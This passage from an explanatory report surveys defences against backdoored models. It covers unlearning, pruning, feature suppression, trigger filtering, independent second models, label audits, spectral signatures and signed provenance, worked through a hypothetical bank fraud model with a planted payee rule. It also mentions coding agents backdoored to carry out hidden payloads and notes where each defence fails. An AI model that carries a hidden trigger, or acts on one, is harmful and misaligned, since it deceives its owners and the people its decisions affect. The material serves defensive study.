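Bouger and colleagues could largely predict which backdoors would disappear. They compared the changes that each removal made inside the model, and an untargeted backdoor tended to stop working once those changes resembled the effects of removing it directly closely enough. A model's owner can't use this as a check, though, because the comparison requires inputs that contain the unknown trigger. All eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. In one test, the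 researchers gave the positive-tone backdoor a row of emoji as its trigger instead, and removing the French backdoor then had little effect on it.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report in *BackFlush* that the planted material need not be a backdoor. They train the suspect model on science questions, then make it unlearn them by reversing the direction of its internal representation of those questions, while continuing to train it on ordinary ones. In three models, attack success fell from 93–99% to about 1%. Accuracy without the trigger rose or fell by less than two percentage points. Perplexity on simple stories rose by 11–25%, so the models predicted ordinary text somewhat less well.

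If this result holds up, an owner would not have to guess the payload, but there are reasons for caution. The payloads included fixed false or hateful statements, which resemble the kind that survived best in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. The study did not compare against a model given the same extra training without the unlearning step, so it is unclear which step removed the backdoor. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of two of its three models, listing about 1 billion weights in the text but 7 or 8 billion in the results table. None of these three studies tested an adaptive attacker.

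### Removing or suppressing parts of the network

Pruning deletes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller. It would be a good defence if the backdoor sat in parts the model hardly needs for anything else. Hughes and colleagues tested this on the *ToxScreen* models and got mixed results.

For backdoors that stop refusals, deleting half of the attention heads (the units that draw information from other tokens) cut average attack success from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of the layers that process each token separately cut it to about 7%. Either way, the models kept only about three-quarters of their MMLU score. Deleting half of the individual weights across the whole model cut attack success to 2% but lowered the MMLU score to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

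Backdoors that changed the model's tone were harder to remove. Deleting half of the heads or layers cut their success rate from 46% to about 26%, but also lowered the MMLU score from 58% to 44%. Deleting 90% raised the rate of negative answers to between 61% and 81% and reduced MMLU to the level of guessing. This rise has little practical importance because such a damaged model is useless, but it shows that a damaged model may lose its abilities before it loses its backdoor.

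The table compares the methods that need no knowledge of the trigger. The first and last rows are averages over several models, and the others are single models:

| Method | Model | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of clean fine-tuning | SmolLM2, 360 million weights | 100%, 99% | Accuracy 87%, 87% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, 58% | Helpfulness 5.3, 5.4 |
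| Planting and unlearning a backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, 1% | Helpfulness 5.3, 5.4 |
| Planting and unlearning a backdoor | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 78%, 0% | Helpfulness 4.6, 4.0 |
| *BackFlush* | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 94%, 1% | Perplexity 5.7, 6.4 (lower is better) |
| Deleting half of the attention heads | *ToxScreen* models | 21%, 10% | MMLU about a quarter lower |

A more selective method suppresses particular features instead of deleting whole components. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five features stood out in at least two of the first three backdoors they studied. They then suppressed each of these features in models with other backdoors.

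No single feature worked against every backdoor. One reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of reviews, but by only 44% for one that made it refuse harmless requests. Another stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the misjudged reviews. When the backdoor came from direct changes to the weights instead of poisoned data, the best feature reduced its success by 42%. The researchers regard this kind of suppression mainly as a way to study backdoors, not as a ready-to-use defence.

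Blocking the shared features worked better when Mahmoud and colleagues did it while the model was learning from poisoned data. In the same Qwen model, a backdoor that suppressed refusals then succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%, and one that gave dangerous advice to users in a particular country succeeded 2% of the time instead of 89%. In a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, the country backdoor still succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 32% without blocking. Mahmoud and colleagues have not tested their method against attackers who adapt to it. Only an owner who runs the training can block features this way, so it could help a bank that trains on a supplier's records but not one that buys a finished model.

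### Keeping the trigger away from the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares two ways to stop a trigger word from working once a scan of the weights has found it. The first edits the model's early layers so that they no longer react to the word. The second leaves the model unchanged and deletes the word from every prompt, so the model never receives the trigger and can't respond to it.

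Across six backdoored models, the edit cut average attack success from 100% to 10%, and deletion cut it to 5%. Accuracy without the trigger was 86% after the edit and 88% with deletion. Both methods did worst on the trigger "Violet ledger:". The attack still worked 23% of the time after the filter deleted "ledger", probably because the rest of the phrase remained. Deletion takes one line of code, but the owner has to apply it everywhere the model runs, whereas the edit is saved in the model itself.

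The edit can also do harm if the scan picks the wrong word. In a larger set of 17 models, the edit met the paper's standard for a successful repair in 14. In one of the other three, the scan picked "capital", an ordinary word in a task about capital cities. The published averages imply that this edit left the backdoor fully working and ruined nearly all of the model's normal answers.

The bank can use the same idea without finding the backdoor, because it knows which field holds the payee. It can replace every payee's name with the same placeholder before the payment reaches the model. The payee field is then the same for Quillmere Trading and the tax office, so the rule never activates.

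Without names, the model can't use whatever it legitimately learned from them. The bank can measure this loss by running its usual test with and without names. Suppose the model catches 90% of frauds with names and 87% without. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, ten million payments include 20,000 frauds, and the model would miss another 600 of them. The bank could recover some of the loss by giving the model a few facts about each payee, such as whether the account is less than a month old and whether the customer has paid it before. It would have to calculate these facts itself and keep them broad, since an exact opening date could identify Quillmere as well as its name does.

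Withholding the payee's name from the model fails if another field identifies the payee, such as an account number or a note written by the sender. It also fails if the trigger is something else, such as a payment of a certain amount at a certain hour. The bank would then lose useful information and gain no protection against that backdoor.

### Checks that the model cannot switch off

Another approach is to assume that the model may have a backdoor and limit what it can do. The bank could hold every payment above £10,000 to a new payee until someone has phoned the customer. If this applied to 20,000 of ten million payments and each call took ten minutes, the calls would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's full-time work for two people.

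The rule can't depend on the model's score. If the bank called only when the model gave at least a 20% probability of fraud, it would never call about Quillmere, because the backdoor lowers that probability below the threshold.

A thief who knew the limit could send many payments of £9,900. To prevent this, the bank can also limit the total that a little-known payee may receive from all customers before somebody reviews the account. If that limit is £50,000, the thief can't collect more than that before the review, even if the model passes every payment to Quillmere. Honest new businesses would have to wait for their money, though. The bank can also freeze payments to any payee that a customer has reported for theft, which would make the Quillmere rule useless soon after the first complaint. Both measures depend on the payee being the trigger. If the trigger were a phrase in the reference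 field, the thief could spread the money over hundreds of accounts.

The bank could add an independent second model, from a vendor with its own data, and hold any payment that either model flags. If the second model catches 90% of frauds, it would stop about 90% of the stolen payments to Quillmere, no matter how the first model scored them. The bank would have to pay for two models and would hold more legitimate payments. If each model wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments, the second could add up to 50,000 holds for every ten million.

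The payments on which the two models disagree are also useful evidence. If the bank ranks payees by how often the models disagree, a company should come near the top if the first model always passes payments to it and the second nearly always stops them.

All of this fails if both models learned from the same altered records. If each model passes 96% of the frauds that name Quillmere, at least 92% will get past both. Two vendors can share data without the bank knowing, for example by buying labels from the same supplier or starting from the same pre-trained model. The bank should ask each vendor where its records, labels and base model came from, because models from different companies, or with different types of network, can still share data.

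Language models that operate computers, such as the coding agents that Syros and colleagues backdoored, need similar limits. An agent that works on a copy of the files, with no passwords and no network connection, can still receive the trigger and try to carry out the payload, but it can't destroy the originals or send anything out. It also can't do legitimate work that requires the originals, passwords or a network connection.

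### What the training data can reveal

A bank that trains its own model has the altered records, which a buyer of a finished model never sees. The bank can use a program to compare all ten million labels with a record that the labelling team does not control, such as customers' later reports of theft. Checking every label avoids the risk that a random sample of 2,000 could miss the altered ones. Any payment that a customer reported stolen and a labeller marked "legitimate" is worth checking again.

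The comparison detects only frauds that somebody reported, and it fails if the same person can edit both records. It also cannot detect label-consistent poisoning, because every label is correct.

The bank can learn more from the labels by grouping records that share a feature, such as the payee. The altered records all contain the trigger, so grouping by that feature puts their surprising labels together. Suppose the bank trains a model without one supplier's records, then uses it to score those records. The model gives 100 payments to Quillmere an average fraud probability of 90%, but all 100 are labelled "legitimate". If the scores were accurate and the labels honest, about 90 would be labelled "fraud". Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, even if the bank checks 5 million payees.

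This is much stronger evidence than a few missed frauds in a test set, but there could still be an innocent explanation. A foreign hospital, for example, might receive large, urgent payments from honest people who have never paid it before. Somebody would therefore have to investigate the company. The bank would also have to group by the right feature and use a scoring model that wasn't trained on the same poisoned data.

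Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned groups without requiring the feature to be chosen in advance. Both train a model on the suspect data, then examine its activations on the training examples that share a label. The first, *activation clustering*, splits those examples into two groups with similar activations. If the model computes the label "legitimate" differently for payments to Quillmere than for most payments, the altered records may form a small group of their own.

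The second method, *spectral signatures*, finds the direction in which the activations vary most. If *r* is the list of activations for one example, *r̄* is the average for its label and *u* is that direction, then:

- score = ((*r* − *r̄*) · *u*)²

The owner deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. The score is useful only if the poison accounts for much of the variation. When a small share ε of the examples lies a distance *d* from the others, it adds about ε*d*² to the variance. If ordinary examples have a variance of 1 in their most variable direction, the variance added by the poison exceeds that only when *d* is greater than 1/√ε.

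A distance of about 4.5 is enough when 5% of the examples are poisoned. With 100 altered records in ten million, the distance would have to be about 316, so the method would almost certainly pick out an ordinary difference instead, such as that between companies and private individuals. These methods are therefore least useful against the small, fixed amounts of poison that Souly and colleagues studied. Researchers have also built backdoors whose poisoned examples do not separate from clean ones this way. Either method can still be worth running on a small fine-tuning set, where the poison makes up a larger share.

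If the bank finds enough of the altered records and still has a model that was not trained on any of them, it can delete the records it found and retrain from that model. This removes the rule more reliably than any repair to the finished weights.

### Provenance records and signatures

In *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partner agencies advise developers to publish hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. A digital signature also shows which key-holder approved that exact file. In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency, CISA and others recommend recording where training data came from and signing each trusted revision.

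Unless an attacker has stolen the vendor's key, a valid signature on a downloaded model shows the bank that the file is the one the vendor signed, and not one altered on the download site or a poisoned copy uploaded under the vendor's name. It doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. The signature would be just as valid if a labeller had taught the model the Quillmere rule before the vendor signed it. Signing a dataset has the same limit, because the signature doesn't show that the labels are correct.

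A signature also doesn't show that particular weights came from particular data. A vendor can sign a clean dataset and a poisoned model, and both signatures will be genuine. To confirm that the model was trained on that dataset, the bank would have to repeat the training or rely on someone who had supervised it. An exact repeat also requires the same program, settings and random numbers.

A provenance record is most useful once something has gone wrong. If a customer's complaint reveals that the bank's model lets stolen money through to Quillmere, the bank can use a record of who labelled each payment to find the person responsible. It can then recheck everything else that person labelled and identify other models trained on the same data.
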